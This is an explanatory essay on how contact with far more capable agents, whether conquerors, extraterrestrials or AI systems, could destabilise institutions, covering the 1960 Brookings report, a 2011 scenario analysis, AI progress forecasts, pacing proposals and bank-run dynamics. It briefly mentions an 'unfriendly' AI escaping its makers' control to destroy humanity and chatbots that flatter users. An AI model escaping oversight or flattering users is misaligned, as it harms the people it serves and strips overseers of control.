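# How sudden contact with far more capable agents could destabilise societies

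## What contact with more capable agents means, and the scenarios drawn up for it

Contact with more capable agents occurs when a society begins to feel the effects of others whose technology or intelligence far exceeds its own. These agents may be humans (as when European ships reached the Americas), machines, or an extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI), meaning any technological civilisation that did not originate on Earth. Historians and anthropologists have studied the human cases. Scientists in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have speculated about alien ones since about 1960, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask similar questions about systems that people are building. In each case, the question is what happens to the weaker side's government, economy, knowledge and beliefs.

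Contact here means any event through which a more capable party begins to affect a less capable one, even if the two never meet. If a radio telescope picks up an artificial signal from another star, that counts as contact, because the news alone can change what people believe and do. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) uses the word just as broadly, for any way in which an extraterrestrial intelligence affects humanity.

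The newcomers are the more capable party, such as the Spanish soldiers who landed in Mexico with Hernán Cortés in 1519. The host society is the less capable party, whose institutions are at risk. In Mexico, the host society was the Aztec Empire.

The capability gap is the difference between what newcomers and hosts can do, and it is rarely the same in every field. A ship's crew with rifles may be far better armed than the islanders they meet but know far less about which reefs are dangerous and which plants are safe to eat.

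Destabilisation is change that a society's institutions cannot absorb, so that they stop functioning or are no longer under the society's control. If software let anyone file a competent lawsuit for pennies, courts might receive more cases in a week than their judges could hear in a year, and they could no longer settle most of the disputes brought to them. Large changes do not always destabilise a society. When a country moves most of its workers from farms to factories over a century, its schools, cities and laws may well keep up.

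### The Brookings report of 1960

In November 1959 NASA, the US space agency, hired the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, to design a programme of studies on how the peaceful use of space might affect society. The law that created NASA had made such long-range studies one of the agency's objectives. Donald N. Michael, a social psychologist, led a team of seven collaborators, who interviewed more than 200 people and delivered their report a year later. Most of it concerns communications satellites, weather forecasting, the space industry and foreign policy. Extraterrestrial life takes up about two of its 186 pages, according to the Brookings Institution's *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*, a later account of the project.

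People still cite the report for the warning on those two pages. Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960), in *Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities*, wrote that societies sure of their own place in the universe had "disintegrated when confronted by a superior society", while others had survived, though changed. In the full report, part of which appears in Gizmodo's *The Brookings Institution Gave NASA Advice About Extraterrestrial Life*, the societies fell apart after having to associate with "previously unfamiliar societies espousing different ideas and different life ways", and those that survived usually changed their values, attitudes and behaviour. The summary therefore attributes the harm to the other society's superiority, while the full text attributes it to unfamiliarity, which could do damage even between societies of equal strength.

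The evidence behind the warning is thin. Michael and colleagues appealed to "anthropological files" with many examples, but the passage names no society and gives no count of how many collapsed and how many adapted. A companion volume, *Footnotes for Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (1960), suggests a comparative study of what had shaped the responses of "primitive" societies to technologically advanced ones. It adds that "some thrived, some endured, and some died", while the better-known sentence leaves out the societies that thrived. The warning is therefore a hypothesis, and Michael and colleagues did not know how often it held.

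The warning also drew on anthropological files about societies that had met their newcomers in person, but Michael and colleagues expected any discovery in the following twenty years to come by radio telescope, or possibly from artefacts on the Moon or another planet. They excluded face-to-face meetings from their proposals because such meetings implied too much change for research to be worthwhile. A radio detection would be followed by years of silence while signals crossed space. The full report therefore allows that the existence of other beings might become "simply one of the facts of life", or might even draw people on Earth closer together.

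Michael and colleagues had only a few figures, all about what people expected. In the spring of 1960, Jiri Nehnevajsa and Albert Francis of Columbia University had surveyed about 100 legislators and 100 students in both Brazil and Finland. Of the Brazilian legislators, 15 per cent thought that the discovery of a civilised alien species would improve the chances of reconciliation between East and West. Only 5 per cent of the Finnish legislators agreed, and 21 per cent expected the discovery to strengthen the status quo. Readers of the American magazine *Saturday Review* had answered many speculative questions in detail but mostly skipped one about the consequences of finding superior life. Michael and colleagues wondered whether the idea was too foreign to these readers or made them anxious.

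They did think the size of the capability gap would matter. They reasoned that finding plant life or some lesser intelligence on Mars need not change the American public's outlook any more than the discovery of the panda had, but that the results of finding a superior intelligence would be "quite unpredictable". They also passed on a speculation that scientists and engineers might suffer most, because their professions are most closely tied to the mastery of nature.

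The full report recommended two kinds of research. One was a continuing study of what people understand and feel about the possibility of ETI. The other was historical and empirical work on how peoples and their leaders behave when dramatic, unfamiliar events confront them, including how leaders might share such news or withhold it. (Believers in a cover-up have since taken that last question for advice.)

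Little came of these proposals. Dick (2008), in *The Societal Impact of Space Flight*, judged that NASA's mandate to study social effects had "largely gone unfulfilled". *Cultural Aspects of Astrobiology* lists the Brookings study, a study at Boston University and a series of NASA workshops in 1991–1992 as exceptions. NASA was then starting a much larger radio search, which the SETI Institute's *Societal Impact of an ETI Detection (Workshop Findings)* gives as a reason for taking the question of social effects seriously again. Dick also mentions a NASA-funded 1965 book that compared the space programme with the coming of the railways. Its contributors held that historical analogies can suggest possibilities but not predict outcomes. They also cautioned against analogies drawn from vague generalities, and the Brookings sentence about disintegrating societies is one.

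### The scenario analysis of 2011

Fifty years after Brookings, Baum and colleagues, who came from geography, meteorology and planetary science, gathered as many contact scenarios as they could and sorted them by the result for humanity. They objected that earlier writers had tended to assume a single course of events, usually one they hoped for or feared. They divided harmful contact into harm the ETI intended and harm it did not, and divided unintended harm by whether it came through physical presence or through information.

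| Result for humanity | How it comes about | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Mere detection | People learn that they are not alone |
| Beneficial | Cooperative ETI | Shared science; advice on avoiding catastrophe; help with hunger or disease |
| Beneficial | Hostile ETI that fails | Humanity wins and copies the technology left behind |
| Neutral | ETI that nobody notices | It hides, is too far away or takes a form people cannot recognise |
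| Neutral | ETI that people notice but do not much care about | Dull broadcasts; stranded visitors who need looking after |
| Harmful, intended | Selfish ETI, or ETI serving some wider good | Attack or enslavement; destruction of humanity to protect other civilisations |
| Harmful, unintended | Physical hazard | Disease; invasive species; runaway machines |
| Harmful, unintended | Information hazard | Computer virus; dangerous biological knowledge; demoralisation |

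The demoralisation scenario bears most directly on institutions. Baum and colleagues imagine an ETI that is friendly and leaves humanity free to accept or refuse its knowledge, and they argue that the sheer difference between the two societies might still cause the weaker one to collapse. They reason that contact between modern society and stone-age cultures "usually leads to the demise of the more primitive society". They give no count of cases to support this claim, which goes well beyond what Michael and colleagues had said. They also leave out how much of the historical damage was due to disease, which a radio message cannot carry.

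Some worldviews depend on humanity having a unique place in the universe, and people who hold them might regard the mere detection of ETI as a harm. Baum and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake because, if ETI exist, such a worldview was already false before anyone detected them. The logic is fine, but it is less convincing as an account of what happens to a society, because churches, governments and markets respond to what people believe, and a detection changes what they believe. Baum and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that detection could start or worsen conflicts over what a signal means, whether to reply and who should speak for humanity. They also describe a signal so ambiguous that even ETI researchers disagree about whether contact has taken place, in which case the turmoil might cancel out the benefit.

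Some scenarios fit the table's categories poorly. Baum and colleagues classify a malicious broadcaster, one who sends a computer virus or tricks people into building a dangerous device, under unintended harm, although the sender intends the harm. In another scenario, a well-meaning ETI transmits facts about its own biology, and humans use them to make a disease. Baum and colleagues remark that the intent would then be human, but their scheme has no separate category for harm that members of the host society do to one another with what the newcomers provide. That is a serious omission for anyone studying governments, which also have to worry about domestic rivals. The scheme also assumes that each encounter has one general course. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since factions on either side might want different things and a change of leadership could alter an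 encounter halfway through.

They describe the purpose of the exercise as "training our minds". They argue, plausibly, that someone who has thought about many scenarios should be quicker to recognise the pattern of a real contact, even if the details differ. They also claim that any amount of such analysis will raise the chance of a good outcome. This is harder to accept, because they offer no test of it and people who have rehearsed the wrong scenario could just as easily misread a real contact.

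Baum and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their work, which is that they give no probabilities for the scenarios and no magnitudes for the benefits and harms. They warn that harm isn't necessarily likely just because harmful scenarios take up much of the list. To decide whether to send messages into space, for example, one would need these numbers to multiply the probability of each scenario by the size of its benefit or harm and sum the results. A one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths counts as 8,000 deaths in such a sum, and a one-in-a-billion chance counts as eight. For most entries in the table, nobody can tell which figure is closer.

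They still recommend keeping information about human biology out of early messages, and perhaps limiting the messages to mathematics. This would cost almost nothing, so it is easy to defend without numbers. They also suggest that humanity limit its growth and its effect on the environment, in case an ETI sees humanity as a rapidly expanding threat. That would be expensive, and they concede that there may be much stronger reasons for ecological measures.

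Since nobody has observed an ETI, every scenario is an extrapolation from human experience, and Baum and colleagues allow that real contact might resemble nothing people have experienced or imagined. The novelist Iain M. Banks had already described this predicament in *Excession* (1996). He called it an "outside context problem", a danger that a society fails to foresee because nothing in its past suggests it could exist. His example is a prosperous island people, secure against every neighbour they know, who see an iron ship steam into their bay and learn from the armed men on board that they now belong to an emperor.

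### Artificial newcomers

The 2011 scheme by Baum and colleagues already gives AI a small place. Its list of accidents that could harm humanity includes an "unfriendly" AI, built by a benevolent alien civilisation, that escapes its makers' control and destroys humanity in pursuit of whatever goal it has. The same accident could happen with an AI built by humans, and distance would then offer no protection. An exchange of messages with a planet fifty light years away takes a century, whereas an AI system replies in seconds, over networks on which the host society already depends. Baum and colleagues could report only null results from nearly fifty years of listening for ETI, but AI systems are already in daily use.

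As of December 2026, the strongest of these systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, sometimes in large teams. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades, and they write most of the code at the companies that develop them. Over a billion people use AI in some form. Developers' methods for controlling and monitoring their systems remain imperfect. Superintelligence, meaning an AI system or group of systems that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, does not yet exist, and forecasters disagree about how soon it will arrive. But AI already outperforms people in some fields, which is why people now discuss it in terms once used for explorers and aliens.

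The parallel is limited because artificial newcomers are built, owned and sold by companies inside the host society, rather than arriving from elsewhere on a particular day. They also learn much of what they know from human writing. A government has options that the Aztec rulers lacked, such as inspecting the systems before release, but it also has citizens and firms with a strong interest in letting them in.

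Baum and colleagues classify contacts by how they turn out for humanity as a whole. That leaves open what happens to a government or an economy along the way, which depends on several separate mechanisms. The width of the capability gap and the speed at which it opens affect all of them, and so does the host government's response. What the newcomers want may matter less than people usually assume. Roughly in the order in which a contact would set them off, the mechanisms are:

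- News of the contact moves markets and public opinion before anyone knows what it means.
- Disease kills the people who govern, farm and fight for the host society.
- A small force of newcomers gains lasting control of a large state.
- Rivals within the host society fight over new weapons and over exclusive access to the newcomers.
- Trade displaces local work and leaves the hosts reliant on things they can no longer supply themselves.
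- Rulers and priests lose standing, and people lose the beliefs that supported their institutions.
- Scientists and other experts lose their role as better answers come from outside.

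## How wide the capability gap would be and how fast it would open

### The age of extraterrestrial newcomers

If people detect another civilisation, it will probably have used technology for much longer than humans have. Humans have broadcast by radio for only about a century. The astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out in 1994 that two civilisations are unlikely to develop at the same time and pace. Others should therefore be far behind humanity or far ahead of it, and radio telescopes cannot detect those far behind.

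A simple model gives a rough idea of how likely another civilisation is to be older than ours. Suppose that civilisations arise at a constant rate and that each has the same chance of ending in any year. Their lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution, with many short lives and a few very long ones. If the mean lifetime is T years, a fraction exp(−A/T) of the civilisations that arose A years ago are still alive. Adding up the survivors from every starting date shows that exp(−A/T) is also the share of living civilisations older than A years. With a mean lifetime of 10,000 years, about 99 per cent are older than 100 years, and half are older than 6,900 years. With a mean of 1,000 years, 90 per cent are older than 100 years. A civilisation that has had radio for a century would be in the older half only if the mean lifetime were below about 144 years.

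Nobody knows T, however. In *Contact Inequality*, Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) built a model that allows for this uncertainty. They argue that even if most civilisations die young, the first one humans meet need not be short-lived, because long-lived civilisations are around to be met for longer. Similarly, thousand-year-old trees might make up 1 per cent of all the trees that ever sprouted in an old forest, but 10 per cent of those standing today.

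In the model, a civilisation's lifetime L has the density (1/τ)exp(−L/τ), where τ is the mean (the T of the simple case). Kipping and colleagues chose this form mainly because it is simple. It also fits fairly well with the lifespans of biological families in the fossil record and with a list of past human civilisations whose mean lifetime is 336 years. A civilisation that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to exist when humans look, so they multiply the density by L. After rescaling, the lifetime density for detected civilisations is (L/τ²)exp(−L/τ), which has a mean of 2τ. Detection is equally likely at any point in a civilisation's life, so the average age at detection is half the mean lifetime, or τ. The selection effect therefore doubles the expected age from τ/2 to τ.

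To handle the unknown mean lifetime τ, Kipping and colleagues use the only evidence available, which is that human technology has survived to its present age. They combine this with a prior (a probability distribution meant to express ignorance) and average over every value of τ up to a maximum that they leave open. If that maximum exceeds about 2.7 times the present age of human technology, a detected civilisation is more likely than not to be older than humanity's. Counting from the first radio transmissions, this requires only that the mean lifetime could be as long as 270 years. Their prior is proportional to 1/√τ. The usual choice for a mean lifetime, 1/τ, raises the threshold to about 3.3, which hardly matters if civilisations could last for millions of years.

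The "inequality" in the paper's title is a comparison with wealth. Kipping and colleagues calculate a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one party has everything. If humanity's age is typical of technological civilisations, the coefficient is 0.57, and the oldest 1 per cent take part in four times their proportional share of first contacts.

The model's weakest assumption is that the chance of detection rises in proportion to lifetime. If old civilisations build stronger beacons, the bias towards older civilisations is larger than the model implies. If they learn to hide, or their technology becomes hard to tell from nature, the bias shrinks, and it reverses if a longer life lowers the total chance of being seen. Kipping and colleagues think concealment and natural-looking technology are unlikely to dominate, because satellites, pollution and waste heat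 keep human technology detectable even as radio leakage declines, and hiding it would take deliberate effort and a lot of resources. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't deserve much weight because it extrapolates from one species a century into its radio age.

Civilisations would have to last even longer to hold a conversation. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) derives a minimum lifetime of roughly 3,000 years for a civilisation to send a message to a neighbour and receive the answer.

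Kipping and colleagues call superior technology "the obvious expectation" in an older civilisation but concede that age does not ensure it. A civilisation might stop developing once it has what it wants, lose skills that it no longer practises or use up its best resources. It might also reach physical limits, after which another million years would add little. China, for example, had a far longer history as a state than Britain, yet British warships defeated it in the war of 1839–42. The capability gap also varies by field, so a civilisation with superb transmitters could still know nothing about human bodies or human politics.

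AI systems are much younger than the human societies they are joining, so the width of the capability gap depends almost entirely on how fast it opens. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the best language models of 2019 as barely coherent. Within seven years, AI systems were proving famous conjectures.

### How fast institutions can respond

Suppose a parliament needs three years to notice a problem, draft a law and bring it into force, and the newcomers' capability doubles every year. By the time the law applies, they are eight times as capable as they were when the problem arose. If their capability doubles every three months, the same three years contain twelve doublings, and they become 4,096 times as capable. In general, the factor is 2^(D/d), where D is the institutional delay and d is the doubling time.

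| Doubling time | Growth while a three-year law passes | Time allowed if growth is to stay within eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 36 months |
| 7 months | About 35 times | 21 months |
| 3 months | 4,096 times | 9 months |

The middle row is close to what researchers have measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in early 2025 that the length of the machine-learning tasks leading AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, if leading systems can complete one-hour tasks when a bill is introduced, they can complete 35-hour tasks by the time the bill becomes law.

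The table exaggerates the problem in some ways. Capability has no natural unit, and a system that can complete tasks 4,096 times as long is not 4,096 times as dangerous. A law that makes a developer liable for damage goes out of date more slowly than one that lists forbidden functions. Governments can also issue emergency orders in days, and Japan's rulers rebuilt much of their state within a generation of being forced to open their ports. But the timetables of courts, elections and schools are hard to shorten.

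MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while human thought does not, which leaves people less time for each decision. By contrast, if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. They imagine the technical changes of 1925–2025 squeezed into ten years, so that the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the situation to technology changing at its historical rate while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They accept that AI advisers could make some of those minutes more productive, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck.

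A radio signal from 50 light years away presents the opposite combination. The capability gap may be enormous on the day of detection, but one exchange takes a century, in which the parliament in the example could pass 33 laws one after another. Contact could move faster if the senders packed a whole library into the first message, since the pace would then depend on how quickly people could decode it, or if they had left a probe in the solar system, which could answer within hours. AI developed inside the host society starts with a small gap, or one that favours the hosts, and the gap can widen as fast as the developers can improve the AI. The developers will often know about a new ability months before any legislator does.

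### The case for sudden arrival

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year at most. On their figures from early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing hardware available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these rates would let developers run about 25 times as many equally able AI systems each year as the year before. This adds little to total research effort while AI contributes only a small part of it. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, growth in the total jumps from 4 per cent a year to something near the AI rate.

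Discoveries grow more slowly than research effort because the easy ideas run out and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard growth model and calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort, which is close to one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, where developers can no longer scale up training runs, AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. That is a thousand times more growth than needed even when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment.

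With a margin that large, errors of a factor of ten or a hundred in the inputs make little difference. The argument is weaker where it assumes that thinking can substitute for everything else research needs. Cleverer designers cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average rate of progress across all fields does not have to wait for the slowest one, and that AI could design far better experiments. Their reply works for the average, but people are affected by particular technologies, and the gap would open very unevenly across them. A society that got a century's progress in mathematics and computer science but only an ordinary decade's progress in medicine would find its hospitals largely familiar and its computer security broken.

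MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, which then improves it further. Such loops often fizzle out. As they note in a footnote, the Xerox 914 copier of 1959 presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next one, but photocopying technology did not then improve explosively. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. They put the chance of this at roughly even, and their conservative scenario does not depend on it.

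MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it likely that AI would match human research effort within two decades, and possible well within one. More recent forecasts give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, revised its dates in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

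Lifland and colleagues' biggest single piece of evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR spent three months embedded in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They then extrapolated several trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, and most of the resulting dates fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

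This is better evidence than speculation about future feedback loops, because METR was estimating an acceleration already under way. But it concerns only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, the case for 2027 would be much weaker. In August, the most aggressive version of the group's own model put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues have only tentative explanations for the miss, and say they published in a hurry and may have made errors. Earlier in the year, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved the date by which AI might replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters are responding to real news, but dates that move this far within months should have wide error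 bars.

### The case for slow spread

Rapid progress inside AI companies would not necessarily change the rest of the world quickly. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Someone could accept the first two claims and still doubt the third.

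In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject fast takeoff and regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, much as electricity did. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people and firms have to adopt them, and use has to spread through the productive parts of the economy. Each step can only happen so fast, so a better model does not change a hospital or a bank on the day of its release.

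Electricity in factories shows how long the later steps can take. American companies could buy electric power from central stations in the 1880s. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for a large electric motor gained little, because the belts and shafts that carried power around the building still determined where each machine stood. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given machines their own motors and rearranged factories around the flow of work. They also had to retrain workers and wait for old buildings to wear out.

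Slow spread would give institutions time to adjust, but they would still have to work out what to adjust to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that "normal" does not mean predictable. They point out that the popularity of AI companions, and the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers. As recently as November 2026, the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, described people taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

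A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, because an ordinary technology and an explosion could both start slowly. The pace of adoption so far therefore cannot show which one we are seeing.

The two camps also look at different parts of the economy. An AI company that uses its own models for research faces few of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital. Its staff understand the tools, it can reorganise work around them at once, and it has no customer to persuade. The acceleration METR found was in such a company. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most of the economy while Lifland and colleagues are right about the developers. In that case the capability gap would open first between a few companies and everyone else,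 including the government. Officials who watched employment and productivity for signs of trouble would see few until late.

### Slowing the arrival on purpose

Newcomers, or the people who build them, may be able to choose how quickly contact unfolds. In the 1980s the atmospheric scientist James Deardorff suggested that an advanced civilisation that already knew about Earth might keep its distance and let evidence leak out gradually, so that people could get used to the idea before open contact. The proposal is hard to test, because a planned trickle of weak evidence would look much like a series of mistakes and hoaxes. It also deals only with the shock of the news, because a gradual introduction would not reduce the visitors' lead in technology.

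Slowing AI development would make the gap open more slowly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

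On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The delayed training run appears to have very little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the run will start later but with better methods. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company keeps to it throughout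 the period of rapid progress. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also ran the group's latest forecasting model. In their runs, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A delay of 126 days is about a ninth of the time the parliament in the earlier example needs to pass one law. These results do not independently confirm Lifland's, since they come from the same family of forecasting models, which had just failed to predict the acceleration at Anthropic. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the estimated delays.

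Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates none of the announced measures would gain nearly that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

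## How markets and the public would react to the first news

News of contact can cause harm before the newcomers do anything, because people act on what they expect to happen. In January 2026 a former Bank of England analyst, Helen McCaw, wrote to the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, urging him to plan for a financial crisis that such news might start. She had in mind a US government announcement that a non-human intelligence is behind unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the official term for UFOs).

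According to The Independent's *Bank of England must plan for a financial crisis triggered by aliens*, McCaw expects the announcement to cause "ontological shock", the distress of finding that one's picture of reality is wrong. Some investors would expect catastrophe and others sudden riches, so prices would swing violently. Confidence could then collapse because nobody would know how to value assets by "any of the familiar methods", and banks might fail. Investors might rush to buy gold, or sell it because they expect spacefaring technology to make it plentiful soon. VCPost's *Alien Disclosure Could Trigger Total Financial Instability, Former BoE Analyst Warns* (2026) lists civil unrest as the final step.

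McCaw had made the case at greater length in *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2024), which adds that rumours of new technology could disrupt markets even without official confirmation. She also worries that some central banks would know more about UAP than others, and that they would fail to coordinate as a result. Governments failed to coordinate in September 2008, for example, when Ireland guaranteed all deposits at six institutions and savers elsewhere in Europe moved their money there. McCaw wants the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, to assess the danger in advance.

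The weak point in McCaw's argument is her premise that UAP are real objects with technology beyond anything known. She treats this as settled, although she draws on testimony about secret US programmes that she herself calls unproven. She does not estimate how likely an announcement is or how far prices would fall. But an official announcement could frighten depositors even if it were false, so the financial part of her argument can be judged separately from her claims about UAP.

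The Independent reported no reply from Bailey. In July he told a parliamentary committee that AI and cybersecurity were "an area of keen interest" for the Bank (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). Disruption Banking found social media users joking about "buying the alien dip" and others who thought the story was fake. GlobalCapital's editorial *Davos or Davros* (2026) called the idea ridiculous on paper but somewhat useful as a drill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once used a zombie apocalypse to teach people how to prepare for real emergencies.

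### How a bank run works

McCaw told the share-trading company Freetrade, in its *Unknown unknowns*, that banks are vulnerable to a crisis of confidence "whether real or imagined". The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 why even an imagined crisis can make a bank fail. Banks let depositors withdraw at any time but lend most of the money out for years. A bank that needs cash quickly has to sell those loans for less than they would eventually pay.

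Suppose a bank owes 1 to each of 100 depositors. Its assets are worth 100 if it keeps them but only 70 if it sells them at once. To pay ten depositors who withdraw early, it must sell assets that would have been worth 14.3 if kept. That leaves 85.7 for the other 90 depositors, or 0.95 each. Each depositor's best choice therefore depends on what the others do.

| Other depositors who withdraw now | What one depositor gets by waiting | What the same depositor gets by withdrawing now |
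|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | A 70 per cent chance of 1 |

If everyone waits, everyone gets paid. (In the full model, waiting also earns interest, so it is strictly better than withdrawing.) But if everyone runs, the first 70 in the queue get their money and the last 30 get nothing. Anyone who expects the others to run should run too, even a depositor who knows the bank's loans are sound. Real banks hold cash and shareholders' capital, which can absorb a small wave of withdrawals.

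Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the government promises that each depositor will get 1 whatever happens, those who wait lose nothing, so they needn't rush to withdraw and the bank never has to sell its assets. A believable promise may therefore cost the government very little. A central bank can also lend to the bank against its assets, so that the bank doesn't have to sell them for 70.

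Deposit insurance usually has a limit. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw 42 billion dollars in a single day. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the insured limit of 250,000 dollars, and rising interest rates had cut the value of its long-term bonds.

Neither insurance nor emergency loans can restore the value of bad assets. If the example bank's loans are worth only 60 even when it keeps them, someone has to cover the missing 40. An insurance fund can do that for one bank. If every bank has the same problem, the government has to cover the losses, and its own bonds are also promises to pay far in the future. The government could create money to pay depositors in full, but it could not guarantee how much that money would buy.

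The danger depends on what the news implies about long-term assets. A radio signal from 50 light years away would not stop people paying their mortgages next month, and mortgages make up much of what ordinary banks own. But credible news of a cheap new energy source could ruin oil producers and the banks that had lent to them. McCaw's scenario is more dangerous than a distant signal because the technology in it is already on Earth.

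### Whether people panic

Few researchers have tested how people react to such news. Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018), in *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, used software to count words that express positive or negative feelings. They began with 15 press articles and announcements about possible fossils in a Martian meteorite, the odd dimming of a star, and a group of Earth-like planets. They then asked one group of Americans, recruited online, to imagine that scientists had found microbes beyond Earth and to describe how they and humanity would react. Another group, also recruited online, read a real newspaper article about either the possible Martian fossils or a synthetic cell made in a laboratory.

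| Text | Positive words (%) | Negative words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 press articles and announcements | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 501 people on their own reaction to microbes | 5.14 | 1.32 |
| The same number on humanity's reaction | 3.81 | 2.97 |
| 256 readers of the article on Martian fossils | 4.69 | 0.52 |
| 249 readers of the article on a synthetic cell | 5.10 | 2.01 |

People wrote more positively than negatively in every case. One result seemed to conflict with this: when people rated how concerned they would be about risks and how excited about rewards, Kwon and colleagues concluded that the concern was stronger. But they describe a scale on which 1 means strong agreement, and the averages were 4.00 for risks and 2.52 for rewards. On that scale, people agreed more with the statement about rewards, so either the description of the scale or the conclusion is wrong.

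These studies give only weak evidence about how people would react to a more capable intelligence. Microbes in a meteorite can't plan or use weapons, and participants paid a dollar to fill in a questionnaire had no savings at stake. Kwon and colleagues say that intelligent life might produce very different reactions, but also that many Americans already believe intelligent aliens have visited Earth, without this causing disorder. That is somewhat reassuring, but holding a private belief is different from hearing a presidential announcement at the same time as everyone else.

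People expected humanity to take the news much less well than they would themselves, and this gap between the second and third rows matters most for banks. Kwon and colleagues also cite a poll in which a quarter of Americans expected people to panic. In the Diamond–Dybvig model, that expectation can start a bank run by itself, because even a calm depositor who thinks others will panic has a good reason to withdraw their money first.

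People who expect others to panic usually cite Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938, in which news flashes describe a Martian invasion of the United States. The next day, newspapers reported nationwide terror. In 1940 Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, estimated that the broadcast had frightened about a million people.

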